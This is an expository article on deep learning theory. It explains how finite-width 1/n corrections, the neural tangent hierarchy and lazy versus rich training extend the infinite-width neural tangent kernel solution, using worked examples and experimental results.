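# Finite-width corrections to infinite-width neural network training: how far the solutions extend beyond the kernel limit

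## The infinite-width solution and what finite width changes

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training starts from random parameters and changes them in small steps to bring the function's outputs closer to known answers. Each step is easy to compute, but in general nobody can write down a formula for the result, because each step changes the function whose slope determines the next step. Very wide networks are an exception. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that when the layers are infinitely wide, training with a squared loss follows a linear differential equation that can be solved on paper.

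To describe real networks, which have finite width, physicists and mathematicians start from the infinite-width network and add corrections in powers of one over the width. Physicists describe real gases in a similar way, by starting from the ideal gas and adding terms for the forces between molecules. Researchers disagree about how much of real training these corrections can describe and about which infinite-width limit to start from.

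### The network and its training

In a fully connected network, the simplest architecture, every layer forms weighted sums of all the numbers that the previous layer put out. A nonlinear function σ then acts on each sum separately. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. One sum together with its nonlinearity is a neuron. Without biases (constants that many networks add to each sum), the formulas are

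$$z^{(1)}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_0}}W^{(1)}x,\qquad z^{(\ell+1)}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}W^{(\ell+1)}\sigma\big(z^{(\ell)}\big),\qquad f(x)=z^{(L)},$$

where x is an input with n₀ entries, the W's are matrices of weights, and the output f(x) is a single number. The width n is the number of neurons in each hidden layer, meaning each layer between input and output. The depth L is the number of layers.

Each weight starts as an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one. A sum of n random terms of either sign has a typical size of √n, so the factor 1/√n keeps the signal the same size however wide the layer is. Most software omits this factor and draws weights with variance 1/n instead. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) point out in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* that the two conventions give the same training once the learning rate (the step size)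 is adjusted for width.

The output of an infinitely wide network is a sum of many independent random terms, so by the central limit theorem it is Gaussian over random draws of the weights. Bahri, Hanin and colleagues (2023) compute its covariance layer by layer in *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width*. The untrained function therefore stays random at infinite width, and only the equation that governs its training becomes deterministic.

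Suppose the training set has P inputs with targets y₁, …, y_P, and write f_α for the output on input number α. The squared loss is ½ Σ_α (f_α − y_α)². Gradient descent moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Gradient flow is its idealization with infinitely small steps, so that training time t runs continuously. With the learning rate set to one, the parameters θ_p obey

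$$\frac{d\theta_p}{dt}=-\sum_{\beta}(f_\beta-y_\beta)\,\frac{\partial f_\beta}{\partial\theta_p}.$$

The chain rule turns this into an equation for the outputs:

$$\frac{df_\alpha}{dt}=\sum_p\frac{\partial f_\alpha}{\partial\theta_p}\frac{d\theta_p}{dt}=-\sum_\beta\Theta_{\alpha\beta}\,(f_\beta-y_\beta),\qquad \Theta_{\alpha\beta}=\sum_p\frac{\partial f_\alpha}{\partial\theta_p}\frac{\partial f_\beta}{\partial\theta_p}.$$

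In matrix form, df/dt = −Θ(f − y), where Θ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Its entry for two inputs is the dot product of the output's parameter gradients at those inputs, and it determines how strongly an error on one input changes the output on the other. The equation holds at any width, but it is generally nonlinear because Θ depends on the parameters. Θ is therefore random at initialization and changes as the parameters change.

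### Why the kernel freezes

A network with one hidden layer, f(x) = (1/√n) Σᵢ aᵢ σ(wᵢ·x), is enough to show the mechanism. The derivative with respect to aᵢ is σ(wᵢ·x)/√n, and the derivative with respect to wᵢ is aᵢ σ′(wᵢ·x) x/√n. Multiplying the derivatives for two inputs and summing gives

$$\Theta(x,x')=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\sigma(w_i\!\cdot\! x)\,\sigma(w_i\!\cdot\! x')+a_i^2\,\sigma'(w_i\!\cdot\! x)\,\sigma'(w_i\!\cdot\! x')\;x\!\cdot\! x'\Big].$$

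Halverson (2026) stresses in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* that this is an average over n neurons whose weights are independent draws from one distribution. As n grows, the average tends to its expected value by the law of large numbers, and that value is the same for every random draw of the weights.

The kernel also stays constant during training in the infinite-width limit. Every derivative has a factor of 1/√n, so over a finite training time each parameter moves by only about 1/√n. The output still changes by an amount of order one, because about n parameters each contribute a movement of order 1/√n times a derivative of order 1/√n. The kernel, however, is an average over neurons that have each barely changed. It changes by order 1/n rather than 1/√n, because each neuron's leading contribution to the change is odd in aᵢ, which is as often negative as positive, so these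 contributions mostly cancel.

For deep networks of fixed depth trained for a finite time, Jacot and colleagues proved both statements by induction over the layers, taking the layer widths to infinity one at a time. Lee and colleagues widened all layers together and covered unlimited training time. They compared the network with its linearization, the first-order Taylor expansion in the parameters around their initial values. If the limiting kernel has no zero eigenvalue and the learning rate is below a threshold, the two outputs differ by O(1/√n) throughout training.

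### The solution, with two training examples

When Θ is constant, the equation has the solution

$$f(t)=y+e^{-\Theta t}\,\big(f(0)-y\big).$$

The matrix exponential is easiest to understand using the eigenvectors of Θ, the directions in output space that Θ only scales. The component of the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−λt), independently of the other components.

Take two training inputs with

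$$\Theta=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad y=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad f(0)=\begin{pmatrix}0\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvectors are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 3, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 1. The target is half of each, so

$$f_1(t)=1-\tfrac12e^{-3t}-\tfrac12e^{-t},\qquad f_2(t)=\tfrac12e^{-t}-\tfrac12e^{-3t}.$$

At t = 1 the network has learned 95% of the pattern the two examples share but only 63% of the pattern that distinguishes them. The second output starts at its correct value of zero, rises to about 0.19 near t = 0.55, and then falls back toward zero. This happens because the inputs are similar under the kernel, so early updates that correct the first output also raise the second.

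The eigenvalues are much more spread out for real data. For 512 handwritten MNIST digits, Jacot and colleagues computed leading eigenvalues of 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first belongs to a nearly constant function, so an infinitely wide network would correct its overall output level about forty times faster than the next pattern. They took this spread as a reason to stop training early, because they thought directions with small eigenvalues tend to be noisy.

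The same kernel gives the output on an input x outside the training set:

$$f_t(x)=f_0(x)+\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\Theta t}\big)\big(y-f_0(X)\big),$$

where X stands for the training inputs, Θ(x,X) is the row of kernel values between x and each of them, and Θ without arguments is the P-by-P training matrix. After infinite time this is kernel regression, a method much older than the NTK. In the two-example case, if f₀(x) = 0 and x has kernel value 1.5 with both training inputs, its output is ½(1 − e^(−3t)) and ends at 0.5, the mean of the two targets. The main expense is inverting the training matrix, which costs about P³ operations. No trace of the individual neurons remains in the formula.

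### Three departures at finite width

At finite width, df/dt = −Θ(f − y) still holds under gradient flow, but Θ is no longer a single known matrix that is the same for all networks at all times.

The kernel of a width-n network before training, averaged over random initializations, generally differs from the infinite-width kernel by a term of order 1/n, whose size depends on the nonlinearity. *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (Guillen, Misof and Gerken, 2025) proves that for ReLU the diagonal entries Θ(x,x) have no such shift at any order, but finds a shift in sampled networks with GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU. *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Hanin and Nica, 2019) gives an exact formula consistent with the ReLU result. The average of Θ(x,x) is L(½ + |x|²/n₀), which does not depend on n.

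Finite width also makes the starting kernel vary between initializations, because an average over n random neurons has a standard deviation of order 1/√n. Jacot and colleagues plotted the kernel of a four-layer ReLU network for ten initializations each at widths 500 and 10,000. The curves varied visibly more at width 500, but their average was nearly the same at both widths.

For a single wide network this scatter is the largest departure, and also the easiest to remove. One measures the network's own kernel at the start and puts it into the closed-form solution in place of the infinite-width one. Lee and colleagues did so for a network with five hidden layers of 2,048 neurons, trained on 256 photographs of two kinds, and the measured kernel gave the more accurate prediction. Averaging over many networks does not remove the effect altogether, because e^(−λt) is a curved function of λ. If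 an eigenvalue has mean λ̄ and variance s²/n, then

$$\mathbb E\big[e^{-\lambda t}\big]\approx e^{-\bar\lambda t}\Big(1+\frac{s^2t^2}{2n}\Big),$$

and the average prediction changes at order 1/n, the same order as the shift in the average kernel.

Finally, at finite width the kernel changes during training. Jacot and colleagues saw the width-500 kernels grow, or "inflate", over 200 steps, while the width-10,000 kernels barely changed. Lee and colleagues trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers for 131,072 steps on 128 MNIST images and found that the change in the kernel fell roughly as 1/n as width n increased, faster than the 1/√n that their theorem guarantees. Once the kernel Θ depends on time, the exponential formula no longer solves the equation, and Θ needs an equation of its own. Its rate of change depends on a kernel of three inputs, whose rate of change depends on a kernel of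 four, and so on. This chain of equations is called the neural tangent hierarchy.

Only the kernel's movement during training is feature learning. A network whose kernel starts out slightly different but then stays constant still performs kernel regression, with a kernel fixed by the architecture and random weights before training. When the kernel moves, the hidden layers' responses to inputs are changing in a way that depends on the training examples. Some of this movement matters little, though. Multiplying Θ by a constant has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by that constant, so a kernel that only grows in scale speeds up training without changing the order of learning. Jacot and colleagues suggest that this is why their narrower networks converged faster than their wide ones.

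All three departures affect average predictions at order 1/n, so a 1/n correction that improves the match with experiment is not by itself evidence of feature learning. We also need to know which departure produced the improvement.

### Lazy and rich training

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, gave the name "lazy" to training in which a model stays close to its linearization until the algorithm stops. They showed that width as such is not the cause. For the squared loss, training is lazy when

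$$\kappa=\|f(0)-y\|\;\frac{\|D^2f\|}{\|Df\|^2}\ll1,$$

where Df and D²f are the first and second derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. In words, the gradient must hardly turn over the distance the outputs have to travel. Multiply the outputs by a large constant α, with the initial output at zero, and κ falls as 1/α. Any smooth model becomes lazy this way, at any size. For a one-hidden-layer network with a prefactor α(n) in front of the sum over neurons, κ is at most of order 1/√n + 1/(nα(n)). The neural tangent choice α = 1/√n sends this to zero as the network widens, and the choice α = 1/n does not.

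In the opposite regime, called "rich" training, the hidden representations change substantially. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) illustrates the contrast by training a network of 200 neurons to imitate a network of three. With an output multiplier of 0.1, the neurons' weights grow and cluster around the three directions that matter. With a multiplier of 30, the weights barely move, although the loss still falls.

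Lazy training can substantially reduce accuracy. Chizat and colleagues trained widened image classifiers on the CIFAR-10 photographs both normally and with the output multiplied by ten million. A VGG-11 network reached 89.7% test accuracy in normal training and 61.7% in lazy training, and a ResNet reached 91.0% and 56.7%. These gaps overstate the benefit of feature learning, because the lazy networks did not fit even their training images (61.0% and 55.0% accuracy). Chizat and colleagues attribute this to a badly conditioned kernel, in which some eigenvalues are so small that training barely progresses along the corresponding directions. A method with fixed random features had already reached 84.2% on the same task, and normal training improves on that by five to seven points.

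An infinitely wide network can also be rich. Mean-field scaling divides the last sum by n instead of √n, so that f(x) = (1/γn) Σᵢ aᵢ σ(wᵢ·x), and raises the learning rate in proportion to γ²n, so that the output still changes at a finite speed. Each derivative is then of order 1/(γn), and each parameter moves by an amount of order γ at any width. The version for deep networks is the maximal-update parameterization, or μP. The constant γ is the richness; values near zero give lazy training, and γ = 1/√n recovers the neural tangent scaling exactly. At infinite width with γ fixed, the untrained output is zero and the kernel still evolves. The self-consistent equations of dynamical mean-field theory, or DMFT, which follow one representative neuron through training, then replace the linear equation and its closed-form solution.

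### Three positions on finite width

Finite-width corrections can therefore start from either of two infinite networks, and researchers disagree about which one real networks resemble. Lee and colleagues found close agreement between trained networks and their linearizations, even for a wide residual network trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and suggested that a surprising number of realistic networks may be in the lazy regime. Chizat and colleagues concluded that the networks that perform well are far from that regime. The kernel limit needs only small corrections if Lee and colleagues are right, but if Chizat and colleagues are right, the corrections have to account for most of what makes training work.

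One approach starts from the kernel limit and computes the 1/n terms, including the movement of the kernel, as Dyer and Gur-Ari (2019) do in *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams* and as the textbook *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) does. A rival approach starts from the mean-field limit, where features already move at leading order, and uses the 1/n terms for what that limit leaves out, mainly the differences between initializations. A third view is that width should go to infinity together with the number of examples, the input dimension or the depth. Hanin and Nica proved that the NTK of a ReLU network stays random when depth and width grow in proportion.

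## Expanding around the kernel limit: how the kernel moves during training

The expansion around the kernel limit keeps the exponential solution and adds corrections for a wide but finite network. Dyer and Gur-Ari derived the first correction for gradient flow with the squared loss. They start from a single network's measured kernel Θ₀, so they only have to calculate how the kernel moves. Huang and Yau (2019), in *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy*, obtained the same equations at about the same time and proved how long an approximation based on them holds.

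### The chain of kernels

Under gradient flow, any quantity G that depends on the parameters changes at the rate

$$\frac{dG}{dt}=\sum_\mu\frac{\partial G}{\partial\theta_\mu}\frac{d\theta_\mu}{dt}=-\sum_\beta(f_\beta-y_\beta)\sum_\mu\frac{\partial G}{\partial\theta_\mu}\frac{\partial f(x_\beta)}{\partial\theta_\mu}.$$

The inner sum is a dot product between the gradient of G and the gradient of the output on training input β. If G is the output, this dot product is the NTK, and if G is the NTK, it is the three-input kernel. One rule defines the whole family:

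$$O_1=f,\qquad O_s(x_1,\dots,x_s)=\nabla O_{s-1}(x_1,\dots,x_{s-1})\cdot\nabla f(x_s).$$

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters, and O₂ is Θ. Putting G = O_s into the first formula gives the neural tangent hierarchy:

$$\frac{dO_s(x_1,\dots,x_s)}{dt}=-\sum_\beta O_{s+1}(x_1,\dots,x_s,x_\beta)\,(f_\beta-y_\beta),\qquad s\ge1.$$

These equations are exact at any width, provided the network's output is smooth enough in its parameters for all the derivatives to exist.

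The three-input kernel is the one that moves Θ. Written out, it is

$$O_3(x_1,x_2,x_3)=\nabla f(x_2)^{\top}H(x_1)\,\nabla f(x_3)+\nabla f(x_1)^{\top}H(x_2)\,\nabla f(x_3),$$

where H(x) is the matrix of second derivatives of f(x) with respect to the parameters. O₃ measures how much a training step on x₃ changes the influence that x₁ and x₂ have on each other. A model that is linear in its parameters has no second derivatives, so its O₃ is zero and the chain stops at a constant Θ.

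For a real network, the chain of equations generally never ends. Bahri and colleagues compare it to the BBGKY hierarchy in the physics of gases, where the equation for one particle involves pairs, the equation for pairs involves triples, and so on. That theory becomes usable only when a physical argument justifies closing the system. For neural networks, the argument is based on the width.

### Counting powers of the width

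Dyer and Gur-Ari found a counting rule that bounds the size of each O_s. It applies to products of m factors, averaged over the random starting weights. Each factor is the output f or one of its parameter derivatives, evaluated at some input. The derivative indices come in pairs, and each pair is summed over all parameters. For example, the average of Θ(x₁, x₂) has two factors, ∂f(x₁)/∂θ_μ and ∂f(x₂)/∂θ_μ, which share the index μ.

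To apply the rule, draw one dot per factor and join two dots whenever their factors share an index. Each connected group of dots is a cluster. If n_e clusters have an even number of dots and n_o have an odd number, the average is at most of order n^s, with

$$s=n_e+\frac{n_o}{2}-\frac m2 .$$

The reason is easiest to see with one hidden layer, f(x) = (1/√n) Σᵢ aᵢσ(wᵢ·x). Each of the m factors carries 1/√n, which gives the −m/2 in the exponent. Each factor is a sum over the n neurons, and each independent sum can contribute a power of n. But the weights of neuron i appear only in term i, so two factors that share a derivative index must refer to the same neuron. A cluster therefore has only one independent sum.

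Odd clusters count half as much as even ones because the output weights aᵢ have mean zero. Each factor starts with one output weight, and each shared index removes either two output weights or none, so an odd cluster keeps an odd number of them. Its average is zero unless another odd cluster involves the same neuron. Odd clusters must therefore pair up, and each pair shares one sum over neurons.

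For deeper networks, Dyer and Gur-Ari adapted Feynman diagrams, the drawings particle physicists use to organize integrals over Gaussian variables. In a deep network without nonlinearities, the average over the weights is a sum of terms that pair the weights off. Each term corresponds to a diagram, and the number of closed loops in the diagram gives the term's power of n. The diagrams with the most separate pieces have the largest power, which gives the same count of clusters as before.

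The rule gives the order of magnitude of each quantity in the chain. The average rate of change of Θ at the start of training involves O₃ times f, which has four factors in clusters of three and one, so s = 0 + 1 − 2 = −1. The average rate of change of O₄ involves O₅ times f, which has six factors in clusters of five and one, so s = 0 + 1 − 3 = −2. To find the typical size of a quantity in a single network, we apply the rule to its square. O₃ squared has two clusters of three, so its average is of order 1/n², and O₃ in a typical network is of order 1/n. The sizes decrease in pairs, with f and Θ of order one, O₃ and O₄ of order 1/n, and O₅ and O₆ of order 1/n².

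Training does not change this order. Each time derivative adds factors and links to the diagram, but Dyer and Gur-Ari show that it never raises the power of n, so all time derivatives of the average kernel are at most of order 1/n. If the Taylor series in time can also be summed term by term at large width, the average change in the kernel is of order 1/n at any fixed time. This is tighter than the 1/√n bound in the earlier theorems and agrees with the rate Lee and colleagues measured.

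The rule is a conjecture for general networks. Dyer and Gur-Ari proved it for networks of any depth without nonlinearities, for ReLU networks when all the inputs are equal, and for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth nonlinearity. They tested the remaining cases numerically. For networks with three hidden layers and widths from 2⁷ to 2¹³ (128 to 8,192), they averaged each quantity over 1,000 initializations and fitted the power of n:

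| Averaged quantity | Cluster sizes | Predicted bound | Linear | ReLU | tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f times f | 1, 1 | 0 | −0.02 | 0.003 | −0.02 |
| Θ | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| A term of O₃, times f | 3, 1 | −1 | −0.98 | −1.03 | −1.01 |
| The third-derivative term of O₄ | 4 | −1 | −2.01 | −2.01 | −0.98 |
| Two terms of O₃ multiplied | 3, 3 | −2 | −2.05 | −2.01 | −1.99 |

No fitted power exceeds its bound by more than a few hundredths. In linear and ReLU networks, the term of O₄ with a third derivative falls faster than the bound requires. Other terms of O₄ contain two second derivatives and can still be of order 1/n, as in the linear network worked out below. When Dyer and Gur-Ari drew the weights from {+1, −1} instead of a normal distribution, the bounds still held.

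These experiments support only the exponents. The counting rule gives no coefficient, so it doesn't determine whether the 1/n term is 0.1/n or 100/n. Guillen and colleagues later introduced diagrams for computing the corrections themselves. But predicting the training of a single network doesn't require an average, because one can measure that network's O₃ and O₄ before training starts.

### Cutting the chain after O₄

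To obtain Θ and f up to order 1/n, one can ignore everything of order 1/n². The rate of change of O₄ contains O₅ and is therefore negligible, so O₄ keeps its starting value. The remaining equations can be integrated one after another, from O₃ back to f. Each step needs the error f − y only at leading order, because O₃ and O₄ already carry a factor of 1/n. That leading-order error is the kernel solution,

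$$\Delta(t)=e^{-\Theta_0t}\,\Delta_0,\qquad \Delta_0=f(0)-y .$$

The first integration gives O₃. Its starting value changes by O₄ times the error accumulated so far:

$$O_3(t)=O_3(0)-O_4(0)\cdot\Theta_0^{-1}\big(1-e^{-\Theta_0t}\big)\Delta_0 .$$

Here the dot stands for a sum over training inputs in the last slot of O₄. The second integration gives the change in the kernel, Θ(t) = Θ₀ + Θ₁(t), where Θ₁(t) = −∫₀ᵗ O₃(t′)·Δ(t′) dt′. In the basis of eigenvectors eᵢ of Θ₀, with eigenvalues λᵢ and starting errors cᵢ = eᵢ·Δ₀, all the time integrals are integrals of exponentials. Writing q(λ) = (1 − e^(−λt))/λ for the integral of e^(−λt′) from 0 to t, one finds

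$$\Theta_1(t)=-\sum_i(O_3\cdot e_i)\,c_i\,q(\lambda_i)+\sum_{i,j}(e_i\cdot O_4\cdot e_j)\,\frac{c_ic_j}{\lambda_j}\,\big[q(\lambda_i)-q(\lambda_i+\lambda_j)\big].$$

O₃ and O₄ now stand for their values at the start, and Θ₁, O₃ and O₄ all depend on the two inputs at which one evaluates the kernel. The last integration puts the moving kernel back into the equation for the output:

$$f(t)=y+e^{-\Theta_0t}\Big(1-\int_0^tdt'\,e^{\Theta_0t'}\,\Theta_1(t')\,e^{-\Theta_0t'}\Big)\Delta_0+O(1/n^2).$$

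This closed formula describes how a finite network trains when its kernel moves, and it contains only quantities measurable before training starts.

The kernel stops moving once the errors have died away. Letting t go to infinity gives

$$\Theta_1(\infty)=-\sum_i\frac{(O_3\cdot e_i)\,c_i}{\lambda_i}+\sum_{i,j}\frac{c_ic_j}{\lambda_i(\lambda_i+\lambda_j)}\,(e_i\cdot O_4\cdot e_j),$$

and late in training the remaining error decays as it would under the constant kernel Θ₀ + Θ₁(∞). The formula contains the starting errors cᵢ, and through them the targets y. The corrected kernel therefore depends on what the network has to learn, which is impossible for the infinite-width NTK. Golikov, Pokonechnyy and Korviakov, in *Neural Tangent Kernel: A Survey* (2022), accordingly treat its average over initializations as a "label-aware" alternative to the usual kernel. Bahri and colleagues call this "weak"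 feature learning, because the change is small compared with Θ₀.

The eigenvalues in the denominators matter as much as the factor 1/n. An error along a direction with a small eigenvalue decays slowly and keeps changing the kernel as it does. The O₄ term is quadratic in the errors and has two eigenvalues in its denominator. Halving every eigenvalue while keeping O₃, O₄ and the errors fixed would double the O₃ term and quadruple the O₄ term.

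The formula also requires a lot of computation and memory to evaluate. O₄ takes four inputs, so for P training examples it has P⁴ entries, as Golikov and colleagues point out. That is 160,000 entries for 20 examples and about 6 × 10¹⁸ for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Storing the CIFAR-10 array directly would take 25 exabytes at four bytes per entry. The same procedure gives corrections of any order, but each additional power of 1/n adds two more kernels to the chain. The 1/n² terms involve O₆, which has P⁶ entries.

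Gradient descent takes finite steps, which add further corrections. With learning rate η, the Taylor expansion of one update to f contains a term with η² and a second derivative, and a term with η³ and a third derivative. Both are of order 1/n, the same order as the movement of the kernel, while the η⁴ term is of order 1/n². Comparing the continuous formula with ordinary gradient descent is therefore fair only if the learning rate is small. Dyer and Gur-Ari show that the equations for finite steps can still be solved order by order, with sums over steps in place of integrals.

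### Tests on handwritten digits

Dyer and Gur-Ari tested their predictions on networks trained to distinguish two classes of MNIST digits. In one experiment, they used 1,000 images per class, trained for 1,024 steps at a learning rate of 1.0, and averaged over 100 initializations. The average change in one randomly chosen kernel entry fell as 1/n for the nonlinearities they tried.

A second experiment compared the full formulas with individual training runs, using only ten images per class and a learning rate of 0.1. A randomly chosen kernel entry and the output on a random image were plotted against the predicted curves. The agreement was excellent for wide networks and reasonable at modest widths. Every run reached 100% accuracy on its training images. The networks used smooth nonlinearities because the derivation differentiates through the nonlinearity several times and fails for ReLU,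 which needs separate treatment.

The second experiment is a demanding test of the dynamics, since the predicted curves have no adjustable constants and have to match one particular network at every time. But it covers only twenty images and single entries, and it does not measure accuracy on new images, so it does not show whether the kernel's movement improves what the network learns.

### How long the truncated equations hold

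Dyer and Gur-Ari's argument relies on an unproved conjecture and an exchange of limits, and it applies at a fixed time as the width grows. Huang and Yau replaced these steps with a proof for deep fully connected networks and gave an explicit time range. They assume a nonlinearity with bounded derivatives up to order 2p + 1, where p can be chosen. Tanh, sigmoid and softplus (a smooth approximation to ReLU) qualify, but ReLU does not. They also assume that the training inputs have lengths neither very small nor very large, and that any 2p + 1 of them are linearly independent by some fixed margin.

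Under these assumptions, with a probability that tends to one as n grows, the kernels satisfy

$$|O_r|\lesssim\frac{(\ln n)^{C}}{n^{r/2-1}}\qquad\text{for}\qquad 0\le t\le\frac{n^{\,p/(2(p+1))}}{(\ln n)^{C'}},$$

where C and C′ are constants and ≲ means "at most a constant times". Apart from the logarithms, the time range is n^(1/3) for p = 2 and n^(2/5) for p = 4, and it approaches √n for large p. Huang and Yau average the loss over the P examples instead of summing it, so their time t is P times the time in the formulas above.

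The time range comes from a bound on how fast the vectors that make up the kernels can grow. Huang and Yau write every O_r in terms of a finite collection of these vectors and track ξ(t), the size of the largest entry in any of them. They show that the (p+1)-th time derivative of ξ is at most of order ξ^(2p)/n^(p/2). Since ξ starts no larger than a power of ln n, it cannot grow much until t^(p+1) becomes comparable to n^(p/2), which is the time limit in the theorem.

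For the NTK itself they obtain

$$\Big|\frac{d\Theta}{dt}\Big|\lesssim\frac{(1+t)(\ln n)^{C}}{n}$$

over the same time range. The factor 1 + t reflects the chain: O₃ starts at order 1/n, and O₄, also of order 1/n, can make it grow in proportion to time. This proves, for smooth nonlinearities, the 1/n rate that the counting rule predicts.

Huang and Yau then cut the chain at level p by holding O_p at its starting value, and bound the resulting error. Dyer and Gur-Ari's choice corresponds to p = 4. If λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the starting kernel on the training set, the total error in the P training outputs is at most of order

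$$\frac{(1+t)\,t^{\,p-1}\sqrt P}{n^{p/2}}\;\min\Big\{t,\frac P\lambda\Big\},$$

as long as t also stays below a constant times √(λn/P), apart from logarithms. For p = 4 the error falls as 1/n², as the counting rule predicts. It also grows as a power of time, so a wider network allows the approximation to hold for longer.

It is harder to show that the approximation holds until the network has fitted its data, because fitting takes a time of about P/λ. Huang and Yau find that the error stays negligible until then if n is much larger than P^(7/2) for p = 2, or much larger than P³ for p = 3. With λ of order one and the constants ignored, the first condition requires n to be much larger than about 36,000 neurons per layer for 20 examples and about 3 × 10¹⁰ for 1,000, which is wider than any practical network. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the good agreement Dyer and Gur-Ari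 saw at modest widths suggests that they are far too strict.

Huang and Yau were motivated by the fact that convolutional networks had beaten their own infinite-width kernels by 5 to 6 percentage points. They thought the movement of the kernel was the likely cause. Their theorem does not settle this, since it bounds the error of an approximation and does not compare accuracy. It also treats depth as a constant, so it does not show how the corrections grow as layers are added.

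### A network that can be solved exactly

A two-layer linear network with a single training example is simple enough to compare the expansion with the exact answer. Bahri and colleagues study this network for finite learning rates and a target of zero. Here the target is y and training follows gradient flow. The parameters are two vectors u and v with n entries each, the input is x = 1, and

$$f=\frac{u\cdot v}{\sqrt n},\qquad |u|^2=|v|^2=n,\qquad f(0)=0\quad\text{at the start}.$$

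Random weights have |u|² and |v|² close to n and f(0) of order one, so this start is a typical one with its random scatter removed. The derivative of f with respect to u is v/√n, and the derivative with respect to v is u/√n. The NTK is therefore a single number,

$$\Theta=\frac{|u|^2+|v|^2}{n},$$

which equals 2 at the start. Gradient flow changes u at the rate −(f − y)v/√n and v at the rate −(f − y)u/√n. Inserting these rates gives

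$$\frac{df}{dt}=-\Theta\,(f-y),\qquad\frac{d\Theta}{dt}=-\frac4n\,f\,(f-y).$$

Comparing the second equation with the hierarchy shows that O₃ = 4f/n. Applying the rule for the next kernel gives O₄ = 4Θ/n, then O₅ = 16f/n² and O₆ = 16Θ/n². Each pair is smaller than the last by a factor of order n, as the counting rule predicts. The chain closes in this network because every kernel in it is a multiple of f or Θ. With several training inputs and finite steps, however, Bahri and colleagues find that the equations for f and Θ no longer close.

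The two equations have a conserved quantity. The rate of change of Θ² is 2Θ dΘ/dt = −(8/n)Θf(f − y), and the rate of change of 4f²/n is (8/n)f df/dt, which is the same. So Θ² − 4f²/n keeps its starting value of 4. When training ends, f = y, and the final kernel is exactly

$$\Theta(\infty)=\sqrt{4+\frac{4y^2}{n}}=2\sqrt{1+\frac{y^2}{n}}=2+\frac{y^2}{n}-\frac{y^4}{4n^2}+\dots$$

Dyer and Gur-Ari's formula gives the first two terms. There is one eigenvalue, λ = 2, and one starting error, c = −y. O₃ starts at zero and O₄ at 8/n, so Θ₁(∞) = y² · (8/n)/(2 · 4) = y²/n. At intermediate times Θ₁(t) = (y²/n)(1 − e^(−2t))², so the kernel rises from 2 as the output approaches its target.

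The table below gives the final kernel for n = 100. The last column comes from holding O₄ at its starting value, as in the truncated hierarchy, but solving the remaining equations without expanding further in 1/n.

| Target y | y²/n | Exact | First order, 2 + y²/n | Chain cut after O₄, solved in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 2.00998 | 2.01 | 2.00997 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.83 | 3 | 2.78 |
| 30 | 9 | 6.32 | 11 | 5.55 |

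The width is 100 in every row, yet the first-order formula is nearly perfect for y = 1 and wrong by almost a factor of two for y = 30, because the expansion parameter is y²/n rather than 1/n. A network with n = 10,000 and y = 100 therefore has the same final kernel as the network in the middle row. Higher orders do not help once y² exceeds n, because the series for the square root then diverges. For y = 30, the second-order formula gives −9.25, which is impossible for a sum of squares, and the third-order formula gives about 82.

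The geometry of u and v explains why this ratio matters. The two vectors start at right angles, and the product of their lengths starts at n. To reach the target, their dot product must become y√n. If the lengths stayed fixed, the cosine of the angle would have to be y/√n. For small y/√n a slight turn is enough, and the kernel hardly changes. When y exceeds √n, turning alone cannot reach the target, so the vectors must also grow, which raises Θ. In the exact solution the final angle is about 84° for y = 1, 45° for y = 10 and 18° for y = 30.

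The last column of the table separates two approximations that are easy to confuse. Let τ be the accumulated error, the integral of y − f over time. In terms of τ the exact solution is

$$f=\sqrt n\,\sinh\frac{2\tau}{\sqrt n},\qquad \Theta=2\cosh\frac{2\tau}{\sqrt n},$$

and cutting the chain after O₄ replaces these by the first terms of their Taylor series, f ≈ 2τ + 4τ³/(3n) and Θ ≈ 2 + 4τ²/n. These series converge for every τ. The divergence appears only when one eliminates τ and expands the result in powers of y²/n. For y = 30 the truncated chain is therefore 12% too low, while the first-order formula is 74% too high. Dyer and Gur-Ari's closed formula gains its simplicity from the extra expansion, and here that step causes most of the error.

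The ratio y²/n also equals 4κ² at the start of training, where κ is the lazy-training criterion of Chizat and colleagues. The second derivative of f has norm 1/√n and the gradient of f has squared norm Θ = 2, so κ = y/(2√n). Under mean-field scaling the output is u·v/(γn), and reaching a target of 1 requires u·v/√n = γ√n. The weights then have to move as far as they do for y = γ√n in the table, so y²/n equals γ² at every width. For fixed richness γ, making the network wider therefore does not bring it closer to the kernel limit, and for γ above 1 the expansion in this example diverges at any width.

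## Expanding around the kernel limit: the prediction of a fully trained network

The formulas of Dyer and Gur-Ari require the kernels of one particular network, so someone has to build that network and measure its kernels before training it. Another version of the expansion uses only the architecture, the distribution of the starting weights and the training data to predict how the outputs of trained networks vary from one random start to another.

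*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, written by Daniel Roberts and Sho Yaida and based on research with Boris Hanin, calculates the prediction of a fully trained network to order 1/n for deep fully connected networks with the squared loss. This result is the strongest case for starting from the kernel limit, because it includes feature learning and is still a closed formula. Yaida began this line of work in 2019 with a layer-by-layer expansion for untrained networks. According to Kim's *Loop Corrections in Random Feature Models* (2026), that expansion gives corrections to the distribution of outputs and to Bayesian inference, which reweights random networks by how well they fit the data instead of training them.

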